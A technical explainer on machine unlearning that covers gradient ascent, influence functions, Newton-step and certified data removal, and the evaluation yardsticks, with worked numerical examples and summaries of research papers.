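# Removing learned behaviour from neural network policies with gradients and influence functions

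## What is to be removed, and how removal is judged

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove something a model learned in training. A person may ask a company to delete their data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but deleting the record from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Some of the training data may also turn out to be mislabelled or poisoned, or the model may have picked up a habit that nobody wanted. If the offending data is known, the reliable remedy is to delete it and train a new model from scratch. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) noted that training a modern deep network could take several weeks and cost millions of dollars, and most unlearning methods are designed to avoid repeating that training.

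### Policies, losses and gradients

A policy is a function that takes in what a system observes and returns probabilities over the actions available to it. A robot's policy might map camera images to arm movements. A language model is also a policy. It takes in the text so far, and its actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up its answer. An image classifier works the same way, with labels in place of actions. In a neural network, the function depends on many numbers called weights, which training adjusts.

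The adjustment needs a measure of error. The loss on an example is a single number that is large when the policy gives the right answer a low probability. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, so that a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A weight update takes a small step the other way:

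new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Training repeats this on a few examples at a time, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions instead of copying right answers. A reward signal scores the actions, and the updates make high-scoring ones more probable.

No part of the finished weights corresponds to a single example. Each update starts from the weights left by the earlier updates, so an early example alters the effect of every later one. Even an engineer who had saved every gradient could not remove an example's effect just by reversing its steps, because the later gradients would have been different without that example.

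OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small case of a learned behaviour that the developers wanted to remove. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that launch. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, the signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread to samples without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion as in samples with it, and some of the model's own outputs went back into the data for later training.

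OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, but this helps only models trained afterwards. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool, telling it not to mention the creatures, which changed what users saw but not the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the creatures back.

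### Untraining and behaviour unlearning

The forget set contains the examples whose effect someone wants to remove, or examples that illustrate the behaviour to be removed. The retain set contains the examples on which the model's behaviour should not change, usually the rest of the training data. The retrained reference is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and is the standard for judging removal.

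These terms leave open what the forget set is for. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have used one word for two different problems. Untraining means removing the effect of the particular examples in the forget set. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and A for the training procedure, so that A(D ∖ F) is the result of training on everything except F. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so A(D ∖ F) is a whole distribution of possible models. An untraining method succeeds, with tolerances ε and δ, if for every set R of possible models

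Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[edited model is in R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero the two distributions are identical, and no test could tell an edited model from a retrained one. Small positive values allow small statistical differences.

Behaviour unlearning means removing a whole behaviour, including instances that the forget set does not contain. Let G be the complete set of training examples that show the behaviour, and let F be some representative part of it. The method receives F, but its result should be indistinguishable from A(D ∖ G). It has to generalise from the listed instances to the unlisted ones, much as ordinary learning generalises from training examples to new ones. (Triantafillou and colleagues call this goal simply "unlearning" and offer the definition as a sketch.)

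Untraining and behaviour unlearning have the same goal when F equals G, that is, when the forget set holds every training example of the behaviour. Otherwise the goals can differ. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes in which the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model trained without those three examples still classifies the two circles correctly, because plenty of other circles remain in the training data, but it misclassifies the star, because few other stars remain. Perfect untraining reproduces this result. Perfect behaviour unlearning, with "being a circle or a star" as the behaviour, leaves the model no better on any circle or star than a model trained on no circles or stars.

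The same reasoning applies to the goblins. Given a hundred goblin answers out of many thousands, a flawless untraining method would almost certainly leave the goblins in place, and that would be the correct result. Triantafillou and colleagues point to earlier experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a full list of the corrupted examples failed catastrophically when the list was partial.

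The weak part of the definition of behaviour unlearning is G, because in practice nobody can list every training example of a behaviour. For a general ability such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set to list. With large language models, the forget set may not even be part of the original training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that somebody also has to choose where the behaviour ends. A request to remove help with bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well, and the training data does not determine which. Yoon and colleagues would keep the term "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, so the two papers use "unlearning" on its own for opposite goals. Yoon and colleagues accept qualified names such as "behavior unlearning" as a compromise,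 provided that those who use each name commit to a matching reference and test.

### Editing the weights, or finding the data and training again

One way to remove behaviour is to change the existing model's weights directly. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the usual update to raise the loss on the forget set, often alongside ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. However, the procedure doesn't specify when to stop. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call this the problem of missing targets. The loss on a forgotten example should rise only to its value in the retrained reference, but that value is unknown and differs between examples. By the time the last example reaches its target, others have overshot theirs. More careful methods estimate what the forget set contributed to the weights and subtract it. Influence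 functions make this estimate from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

The other route is to find the training examples responsible, delete them and train again. An attribution score, which estimates how much one training example contributed to a chosen output, can rank the whole training set, including examples that nobody had suspected. OpenAI's filter was a crude version of this that used a word search instead of a score, and even that needed some judgement, because most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. A model trained from the start on the filtered data cannot have learned from the deleted examples, but the search may have missed some of the examples that matter or picked out unrelated ones. This route also requires another training run, or at least a rerun of the stage at which the examples were introduced.

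Georgiev and colleagues join the two routes. They train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts, for an input x, how the model's output depends on which examples were in the training set. Each training example i gets a coefficient β_i(x). The prediction for the retrained reference is then

(current output on x) − (sum of β_i(x) over the forget set)

and they fine-tune the existing model to match these predictions on the forget set and a small sample of the retain set. Every example now has a target, so overshooting becomes rare. When they used the true outputs of retrained models as targets, in tests on two image collections, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, and predicted targets worked nearly as well. Those figures leave out the cost of fitting the formula, which is large. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small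 photographs in ten classes, the researchers tried versions that needed between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models. They treat this as a one-time cost to spread over many deletion requests, which is reasonable for a company that receives many and less so for one that wants to remove a single habit.

### The yardsticks

The most direct test of untraining measures how far the edited model is from the retrained reference. Georgiev and colleagues compare 100 edited models with 100 retrained ones. For each input, they measure how strongly each model favours the correct label, then compute the statistical divergence between the two groups, where zero is a perfect match. They report the 95th percentile over inputs as well as the average, so a method cannot score well by matching only typical examples. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) uses a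 "tug-of-war" score, which takes less computation. It finds the gap in accuracy between the edited and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set and a test set, subtracts each gap from one, and multiplies the results. A score of 1 means that all three accuracies match.

For the largest models, a reference model trained without the forget set is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute, such as the last checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training, and stating plainly what it fails to capture.

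Membership inference is another common test of untraining, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. It is poorly suited to behaviour unlearning because the attacker may fail to detect the listed examples even though the model still shows the behaviour, having learned it from other examples.

Suppression of the output is easier to measure than removal, since it only requires counting how often the unwanted answer appears. That count may be enough for a company that only cares that users never see the answer, but it is weak evidence of removal. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to remove them. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still keep the general skill it learned from the traces. Similarly,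 *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that models can pass the usual output tests while substantial information about the forget set remains recoverable from their internal representations.

Specificity is how little a removal method changes behaviour outside the forget set. Zhao and colleagues found that every method they tried did worse when the network represented the forget set and the retain set in similar ways. They suspect, for instance, that pushing the network towards a wrong label for one image also changes its predictions for similar images in the retain set. For untraining, though, specificity should again be judged against the retrained reference. If a useful skill came from the forget set, the reference lacks it, and a method that preserves the skill has not fully removed the forget set's influence.

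Whether removal is worth doing depends on how long it takes, and the measured time depends on which steps are counted. In *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) timed a way of speeding up an existing unlearning method with influence calculations. It took about 182 seconds without its preparation step, close to the 184 seconds of a simpler alternative, but 248 seconds when the preparation was included.

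The last thing to check is whether the behaviour returns after more training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on separate, harmless data tends to bring forgotten content back.

### Why low accuracy on the forget set is not proof

Lower accuracy on the forget set does not indicate better removal when the forgotten examples are chosen at random, although many papers treat it that way. Wu and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that the training examples are independent draws from one population and that the forget set is chosen from them at random. The retrained reference depends only on the remaining examples, so for this model the forgotten examples are equivalent to test examples from the same population. Its expected accuracy on the forget set therefore equals its expected accuracy on new data, which is high for a good classifier.

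Wu and colleagues removed 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10 and retrained an 18-layer network without them. Averaged over three runs, the retrained networks classified 94.75% of the forgotten images correctly, against 94.35% of the test images. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set to 20.02%, which would look like success if removal were judged by that figure alone. But it ruined the classifier, also lowering accuracy to 20.35% on the retain set and 20.39% on the test set. Its tug-of-war score, calculated from these averages, is about 0.01.

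That score can also mislead here. Networks that were only trained further on the retain set had a forget-set accuracy of 99.74%, five points above the reference, yet they still score about 0.94 because random deletion requires so little change in accuracy. A membership-inference statistic separated the models more clearly, at 12.62 for the retrained networks and 2.53 for those with extra training. The aim is to match 12.62, whether that means raising or lowering the statistic.

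Some forget sets require no drop in accuracy. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) also removed 1% of CIFAR-10. A network retrained without the removed images misclassified 5.85% of them when they were chosen at random, and 0.00% when the researchers chose them to be as hard as possible to unlearn.

The proof assumes that the forget set is chosen at random, and other forget sets behave differently. If a training picture of a cat is labelled "chair", only a model trained on that picture is likely to answer "chair", so accuracy on it should collapse after removal. Accuracy should also collapse when every image of a class is deleted, because the reference model then has nothing from which to learn the label. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) studies the deletion of whole classes, so it treats a large fall in forget-set accuracy as part of success. It also tests whether a simple classifier can still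 identify the deleted classes from the network's internal features.

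## A linear classifier: subtracting an example with one Newton step

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, a common linear classifier, turns that sum into the probability of a label. Its loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and a small penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) ensures that the bowl has exactly one lowest point. Full training ends at that point whatever the starting weights or the order of the examples. The retrained reference is therefore a single set of weights, and removing an example only requires working out where the lowest point moves.

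### Deriving the influence formula

Let L(θ) be the total loss over the training examples and θ̂ the trained weights, which minimise it. The examples' gradients therefore sum to zero at θ̂. Let H be the Hessian of the total loss. The example to be removed has gradient g at θ̂ and contributes H_z to H.

Instead of deleting the example at once, lower its weight in the total from 1 to 1 − t. The lowest point then moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new lowest point too, and for a short move it is roughly the gradient at θ̂ plus the Hessian times Δ:

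0 ≈ −t g + (H − t H_z) Δ

The gradient of L itself has dropped out because it is zero at θ̂. Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ t (H − t H_z)⁻¹ g

When t is tiny, the t H_z inside the bracket hardly matters and the shift is t H⁻¹g. The influence function is this rate of change, H⁻¹g. If the same rate held all the way to t = 1, deleting the example would give

influence estimate: θ̂ + H⁻¹g

Keeping the H_z term and setting t = 1 gives a slightly different answer:

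Newton step: θ̂ + (H − H_z)⁻¹g

The influence estimate uses the inverse of the full Hessian, while the Newton step uses the inverse of the retained Hessian, which covers only the examples that stay. Both move the weights in a direction that raises the loss on the deleted example. The inverse Hessian makes the weights move further in directions where the other examples constrain them less.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) derives the formula this way and brought it into wide use in machine learning. (The paper averages the loss over n examples, so deleting an example means changing its weight by −1/n.) The formula comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd data points can distort an estimate. Jaeckel developed it there in 1972 and Hampel in 1974, and Pregibon applied the Newton step to logistic regression in 1981. Datasets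 were tiny in that period, and Koh and Liang mention a 1980 case with 24 examples and 10 weights.

Their own test used 55,000 images of handwritten digits and a logistic regression with 7,840 weights. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on its loss. They then deleted each one separately, retrained, and found that the real change in loss closely matched the predicted one.

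### A worked example with three points

As an example, we fit the model y = θx, which has a single weight, by minimising the sum of half the squared errors on the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4). The best fit is θ = 1.5. Retraining without (1, 4), the point we want to remove, gives θ = 1.0.

Each point's gradient is x(θx − y), so at θ = 1.5 the three gradients are 0.5, 2 and −2.5, which sum to zero, as they should. Each point adds x² to the Hessian, so the full Hessian is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and the retained Hessian is 5. The Newton step gives 1.5 − 2.5/5 = 1.0, which is exactly the retrained answer. The influence estimate gives 1.5 − 2.5/6, or about 1.08.

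Gradient ascent doesn't use the Hessian. With a step size of 0.1, it moves θ to 1.25, then 0.975, then about 0.67. The last column below gives the gradient of the loss on the two remaining points, 5θ − 5, which is zero only at the value of θ that retraining gives.

| Method | θ | Gradient on the remaining points |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.0 | 0 |
| Newton step | 1.0 | 0 |
| Influence estimate | 1.083 | 0.417 |
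| Gradient ascent, 1 step | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gradient ascent, 2 steps | 0.975 | −0.125 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 steps | 0.673 | −1.638 |

Gradient ascent passes the right answer on its second step and keeps going. Each step is 10% longer than the last, because the error on (1, 4) grows as the line moves away from that point.

The Newton step is exact here because squared error is a quadratic function of θ, so its curvature is the same everywhere. The influence estimate underestimates the change because it extends the initial rate in a straight line, while the actual rate increases as the third point loses weight and less data constrains θ. With weight 1 − t on that point, the best fit is (9 − 4t)/(6 − t), which falls at a rate of 0.42 per unit of t at first and 0.6 by the time the point is fully removed.

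### Certified removal

The loss in logistic regression is not quadratic, so one Newton step leaves a small error. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) shows how to limit what this error can reveal about the removed example. It requires the (ε, δ) inequality that defines untraining to hold for every training set and every example in it, with that single example as the forget set. In several of the paper's experiments, ε is 1 and δ is 0.0001, which allows some outcomes to be about 2.7 times as likely for the updated model as for one retrained without the example, or vice versa.

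Edited weights can be close to the retrained ones and still reveal that the removed example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a regression in which each training example has a single non-zero feature that no other example shares. Regularised training gives a feature a non-zero weight only if its example was in the data. If an edit shrinks that weight to 0.001, the model is very close to the retrained one, where the weight is 0, but anyone who sees the non-zero weight can tell that the example was there.

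Their method starts with the Newton step on the retained Hessian. (The gradient g now includes the deleted example's share of the regularisation penalty.) The remaining error shows up as a leftover gradient, as in the last column of the table above. They prove that its length is at most

4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

where n is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the regularisation, C is the largest gradient that any example can have, and γ limits how fast the curvature of the loss can change. The proof assumes that no input vector is longer than 1. For logistic regression C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). Doubling the data roughly halves it, and halving the regularisation makes it four times as large. For least squares γ is zero, so the leftover gradient is zero and ε can be zero as well.

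Even a small leftover gradient may point in a direction that identifies the deleted example. Guo and colleagues hide it with noise. Before training, they draw a random vector b and add the inner product b·θ to the loss, which tilts the loss slightly in a random direction. If a deletion leaves a gradient u, the edited weights are exactly those that retraining would have produced with b − u in place of b. An observer who doesn't know b cannot tell an imperfect removal under b from a perfect retraining under b − u, provided that the noise distribution makes the two vectors almost equally likely. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the guarantee holds as long as the length of u is at most σε/c, where c depends only on δ and is about 4.4 when δ is 0.0001.

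Each deletion adds a bound on the leftover gradient to a running total, and once the total exceeds the limit σε/c, the operator has to retrain from scratch with fresh noise. With the general bound above, the total would reach this limit very quickly, so Guo and colleagues calculate a tighter bound from the actual update and data. In their test on handwritten digits, the tighter bound was several orders of magnitude lower and allowed several orders of magnitude more deletions. The true leftover gradient was still far below this bound, so the method retrains more often than necessary.

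The certificate holds only if the loss is convex and differentiable, the model is regularised, and training reaches the minimum. A deep network's loss is not convex, and Guo and colleagues leave that case open.

### What the certificate costs

The guarantee compares the edited model with a retrained model whose training loss also contains random noise. Both are somewhat less accurate than an ordinary classifier, and the operator accepts this drop in accuracy before anyone asks for a deletion. The experiments mostly measure the size of the drop.

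In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, stronger regularisation and more noise each allowed more deletions before retraining but lowered test accuracy. Deleting some examples also used up more of the budget than deleting others. The ten digits that needed the largest updates were oddly shaped, while the ten that needed the smallest looked like typical 3s and 8s. Removing an unusual example changes the weights more because few of the remaining examples resemble it.

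Two larger tests used a linear classifier on top of a network already trained on public data. On a million scene photographs from the LSUN collection, allowing more than 10,000 deletions before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the ordinary classifier reached 89.0% accuracy, and a small loss of accuracy again allowed many deletions.

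The certificate in these two tests covers only the linear layer, which is enough if the network underneath was not trained on the private data. If it was, Guo and colleagues propose training it with differential privacy, which adds noise throughout training so that no single example can noticeably change the result. They tested this on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At a total ε of about 0.1 and with support for ten deletions, a network trained entirely with differential privacy classified only 22.7% of test images correctly. Using a differentially private network for the features and the Newton method for the final layer raised this to 71.2%, because the final layer needs much less noise and can partly correct for noisy features.

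| Task | One removal | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 or 8 | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN scenes | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST film reviews | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

The method is faster than retraining for a single request, but for LSUN, retraining is faster if many requests can wait and be handled together. Ten thousand separate removals at 0.48 seconds each take 80 minutes, whereas retraining once without all 10,000 images takes about two minutes. The method is most useful to someone who must act on each request immediately, or whose model is slow to train.

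### Removing many examples together

A forget set usually holds more than one example. Guo and colleagues give a worst-case bound on the gradient left over after deletion. This bound grows in proportion to the number of examples deleted if they delete them one at a time and recalculate the Hessian after each, but it grows with m² if they delete m examples in a single Newton step. Deleting ten examples one at a time therefore gives about 10 times the bound for one deletion, while deleting them together gives about 100 times. The single step is less accurate because it is longer and uses the curvature at the starting weights throughout. In practice the penalty was milder, and the tighter bound still grew roughly linearly when they deleted digits in batches of ten.

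The influence estimate can also underestimate the effect of deleting a group of examples. Suppose that the data in the worked example contains the point (1, 4) five times, so that the best fit is θ = 2.5. Deleting all five copies and retraining gives 1.0 as before, and so does the Newton step, but the influence estimate gives 1.75, which is only half of the way there. Deleting one copy would have little effect while the other four remained, and the influence estimate adds up five of these small effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) also points out that a sum of separate effects cannot capture interactions among the examples in a group.

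Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how much this matters on real data. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital records, spam emails and images of dogs and fish. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They made many of the groups from similar examples to try to make the influence estimate fail. They compared the predicted effect of deleting each group with the actual effect of retraining without it. The predicted effects were often far too small, but their order was nearly right. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the two orderings are identical.

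A good ranking is enough to find the training examples behind a behaviour and retrain without them, but subtracting their effect from the weights also requires an accurate estimate of its size. An estimate that is half the true size leaves half the effect behind. The Newton step estimated size much more accurately and very closely matched retraining on most of the datasets.

Koh and colleagues could not explain why the ranking held up so well. They proved that the influence estimate must be too small in some special cases, such as a group of copies of one point. They also built artificial datasets on which the influence estimate and the Newton step predict effects in opposite directions, so the pattern in real data is not guaranteed to hold in general. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a second-order term to the influence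 formula for groups, which brought its predictions for linear models closer to the actual effects.

### As many weights as examples

Deleting even one example can change the Hessian noticeably in the high-dimensional case, where the model has about as many weights as training examples, or more. The Newton step accounts for this change but needs a new inverse Hessian for each group of examples tested. The influence estimate can reuse a single inverse for every group, so people use it at scale.

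*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) offers a compromise that calculates the exact Newton step for each example on its own and adds up the steps for a group. In a linear classifier, this only requires multiplying each example's influence by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. Leverage measures how much of the curvature along an example's own direction comes from that example. In the original three-point fit, the point (1, 4) supplies 1 of the 6 units of curvature, so h is 1/6. The correction multiplies the influence shift of −0.417 by 1.2 and gives −0.5, the exact answer.

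Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction with logistic regressions on images, emails and sound recordings, deleting up to 5% of the training data. In almost every case, the corrected estimate was close to both the Newton step and the result of retraining, while the plain influence estimate was usually too small. On film reviews, the two estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered weights. As they cut the number of reviews, the influence estimate got worse but the corrected one stayed accurate. The correction also gave a better estimate of how much a single mislabelled image, such as a car labelled "truck", had changed the model.

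The correction still works poorly on copies of the same example. With five copies of (1, 4), each has a leverage of only 1/10, and the correction moves the estimate from 1.75 to 1.67, still far from 1.0. The method's theory assumes that different examples pull the weights in largely separate directions. The correction worked on test groups that included clusters of similar examples, but near-duplicates are common in scraped data, and a forget set that illustrates one habit may contain many.

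How the errors grow is now known fairly exactly for one simple case, logistic regression on Gaussian data. Let k be the number of deleted examples, d the number of weights and n the number of training examples, with k and d both much smaller than the square root of n. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, prove that, for a randomly chosen group and apart from logarithmic factors,

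error of the Newton step ≈ kd / n²

distance from the Newton step to the influence estimate ≈ (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5) / n²

When d is much larger than k, the distance is about √(d/k) times the Newton error, so with a hundred times as many weights as deleted examples, the influence estimate is about ten times less accurate than the Newton step. For the worst possible group, the Newton error is (k² + kd)/n². The quadratic growth in Guo and colleagues' bound therefore occurs in this model when the group is badly chosen and has more examples than the model has weights. For random groups, the error grows only in proportion to k.

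Whether one Newton step is enough for a certificate in high dimensions depends on how the certificate is defined. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the numbers of weights and examples grow together in a fixed ratio. They found that, under their definition, one step does not remove enough, but two steps do. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied the same case using a definition based on hypothesis tests and designed for methods that add noise. They found that one step followed by carefully scaled Gaussian noise achieves both privacy and accuracy.

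The Hessian's size becomes a problem in larger models, because it has a row and a column for every weight. A classifier with 784 weights has a Hessian with about 615,000 entries, and a network with a million weights has one with a trillion. Koh and Liang avoided storing it by approximating H⁻¹g iteratively, using products of the Hessian with a vector. Each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, point out that solving exactly can still take longer than retraining, while a faster approximation adds a second error to a formula that is already approximate. They rewrite the calculation so that its size depends on the number of retained examples times the number of model outputs, instead of the number of weights. This helps when a large model has learned from a small dataset, but only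 if the model behaves almost linearly in its weights throughout training.

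## Image classifiers: where the estimate departs from retraining

The Newton step works for a linear classifier because the loss has a single lowest point, training reaches it, and the Hessian there has an inverse. In a deep image classifier, all three conditions usually fail. The loss has many low points, and the one that training finds depends on the starting weights and the order of the images. Engineers often stop training early, to save compute or to avoid overfitting, so the examples' gradients don't sum to zero. The loss often has no curvature in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Even when an inverse exists, practical methods only approximate H⁻¹g.

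A model with two weights, a and b, shows how much the first failure can matter. Suppose the loss is squared error without regularisation, and one training example requires a = 1 while the other requires b = 1. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). Retraining from (0, 0) without the second example gives (1, 0), because nothing moves b. If retraining starts from the trained weights instead, the first example already has zero loss, so b stays at 1. The influence estimate also predicts no change, because the second example's gradient is zero at (1, 1), so both methods leave the whole effect of the deleted example in place.

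### The fragility experiments

Koh and Liang's 2017 paper included one success with a neural network, a small convolutional model with about 2,600 weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether that success extended to other networks. The first was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly and was trained on Iris, a standard dataset of flower measurements. After 60,000 training steps, Basu and colleagues chose the test flower with the highest loss and the most influential sixth of the training flowers. They then removed each of these training flowers in turn, trained for 7,500 more steps from the trained weights, and compared the actual change in the test flower's loss with the predicted change.

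With weight decay (L2 regularisation), the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51 and the Hessian was singular, so the researchers had to add 0.001 to its diagonal to make it invertible. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which makes an estimate based on the local slope less accurate. Using an approximate inverse of the Hessian lowered the correlation only slightly, so most of the error in these small networks had other causes.

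Basu and colleagues then tested the estimates on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The quality of the estimates varied greatly from one test image to another. On ImageNet, even the leave-one-out effect measured by retraining was noisy. Removing one image from a million may change the loss less than ordinary variation between training runs does, in which case retraining gives no stable value to compare with the estimate.

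These experiments established that the estimates often fail, but Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause still unclear. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, they went back over the experiments. They first checked influence functions where the loss is convex, then examined the metrics that researchers use to validate them.

### Five sources of the mismatch

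*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference between the influence estimate and retraining into five terms. It starts with ordinary retraining and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the influence estimate, and each change contributes one term.

The first change to retraining is to start from the trained weights instead of from scratch. The resulting difference is called the warm-start gap. In the two-weight model, it is the difference between (1, 0) and (1, 1). When the loss is quadratic, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest to its starting point, so a warm start keeps anything that the remaining data doesn't contradict.

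The proximity gap comes from the usual remedy for a singular Hessian, which is to add a small number λ to each diagonal entry. This is called damping, and it changes the influence estimate to

θ̂ + (H + λI)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix. Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the retraining loss, which keeps the new weights close to the old ones. Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a stand-in obtained by treating the network as linear in its weights near their current values. Unlike the Hessian, it never has negative curvature under the usual losses.

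If training stopped early, retraining without an example also continues the unfinished training. Bae and colleagues call the effect of this extra training the non-convergence gap. In the three-point fit from the linear case, if θ starts at 0 and takes only two gradient steps of size 0.1, it reaches 1.26, short of the best fit of 1.5. Retraining from there without (1, 4) until convergence gives 1.0, a shift of −0.26. The deletion lowers θ by more than this, but the extra training raises it. The Newton formula, applied at 1.26, leaves out the extra training and gives 0.71. This is much closer than 1.0 to the 0.75 that a model would reach if trained from 0 for the same two steps without (1, 4). Bae and colleagues similarly argue that, to the extent this gap causes the mismatch, the influence estimate is more useful than retraining.

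The fourth term, linearisation error, arises because the influence estimate extends the initial rate of change in a straight line, as in the linear case. The fifth, solver error, comes from approximating H⁻¹g and stopping the calculation early. Koh and Liang had reported that the LiSSA approximation was more accurate than conjugate gradient. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to Koh and Liang's software, which used a different damping strength for each method.

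They measured all five terms on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer language model. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. All the terms were small for logistic regression. In neural networks, the first three terms were much larger than the last two, by a factor of at least ten for most networks. In the language model, which they trained for only ten passes through the data, the non-convergence gap was the largest term.

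Weight decay reduced every term, in line with the Iris results. However, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth, whereas Basu and colleagues had found a large one. Increasing the damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it cannot remove the mismatch entirely. Deleting more data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap, which matters for removal because a forget set may contain thousands of examples.

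### What influence estimates do track

Bae and colleagues then asked what the influence estimate would match if the first three terms were not treated as errors. Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For a network with trained weights θ_s and a deleted example z, it is the set of weights θ that minimises

(sum of D_i(θ, θ_s) over the training examples) − (loss on z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖²

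D_i is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on example i has moved from the old output. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the two. For the usual classification loss, minimising it is equivalent to training the network on its own old predictions instead of the labels. The first term therefore keeps the predictions close to the old ones, the second makes the network worse on z, and the third keeps the weights close to the old ones. The old weights minimise the first term whether or not training had finished, so the result does not include the effect of further training.

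The table below shows the rank correlation between the influence estimate and three versions of the true change in test loss after deleting one image. The networks were trained on a tenth of the standard handwritten-digit dataset.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
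| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual figures are imprecise because there were only 20 deletions per network, but the overall pattern is clear. The influence estimate is almost no help in predicting the result of retraining from scratch, though it usually predicts the PBRF well.

That is a problem for untraining, which is judged against the retrained network. Even a perfect influence calculation would only bring the network close to the PBRF, a network that does worse on z but has otherwise changed as little as possible. Suppose a photograph of an unusual dog helped the network learn to recognise several similar dogs in the training data. A network retrained without it might get those dogs wrong, but the PBRF's objective penalises any change in the predictions on them. In the two-weight model, the PBRF is (1,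 1), so the deleted example's effect remains in full.

### Scrubbing the weights or matching the outputs

Weight scrubbing deals with the leftover error by adding noise. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto introduced it for deep networks in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2020). *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to each weight in proportion to the weight's importance for the forget set relative to the retain set. The Fisher information measures this importance, and for the usual classification loss it is the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix. The noise therefore barely changes weights that many retained images depend on and is largest for those that matter mainly for the forgotten images.

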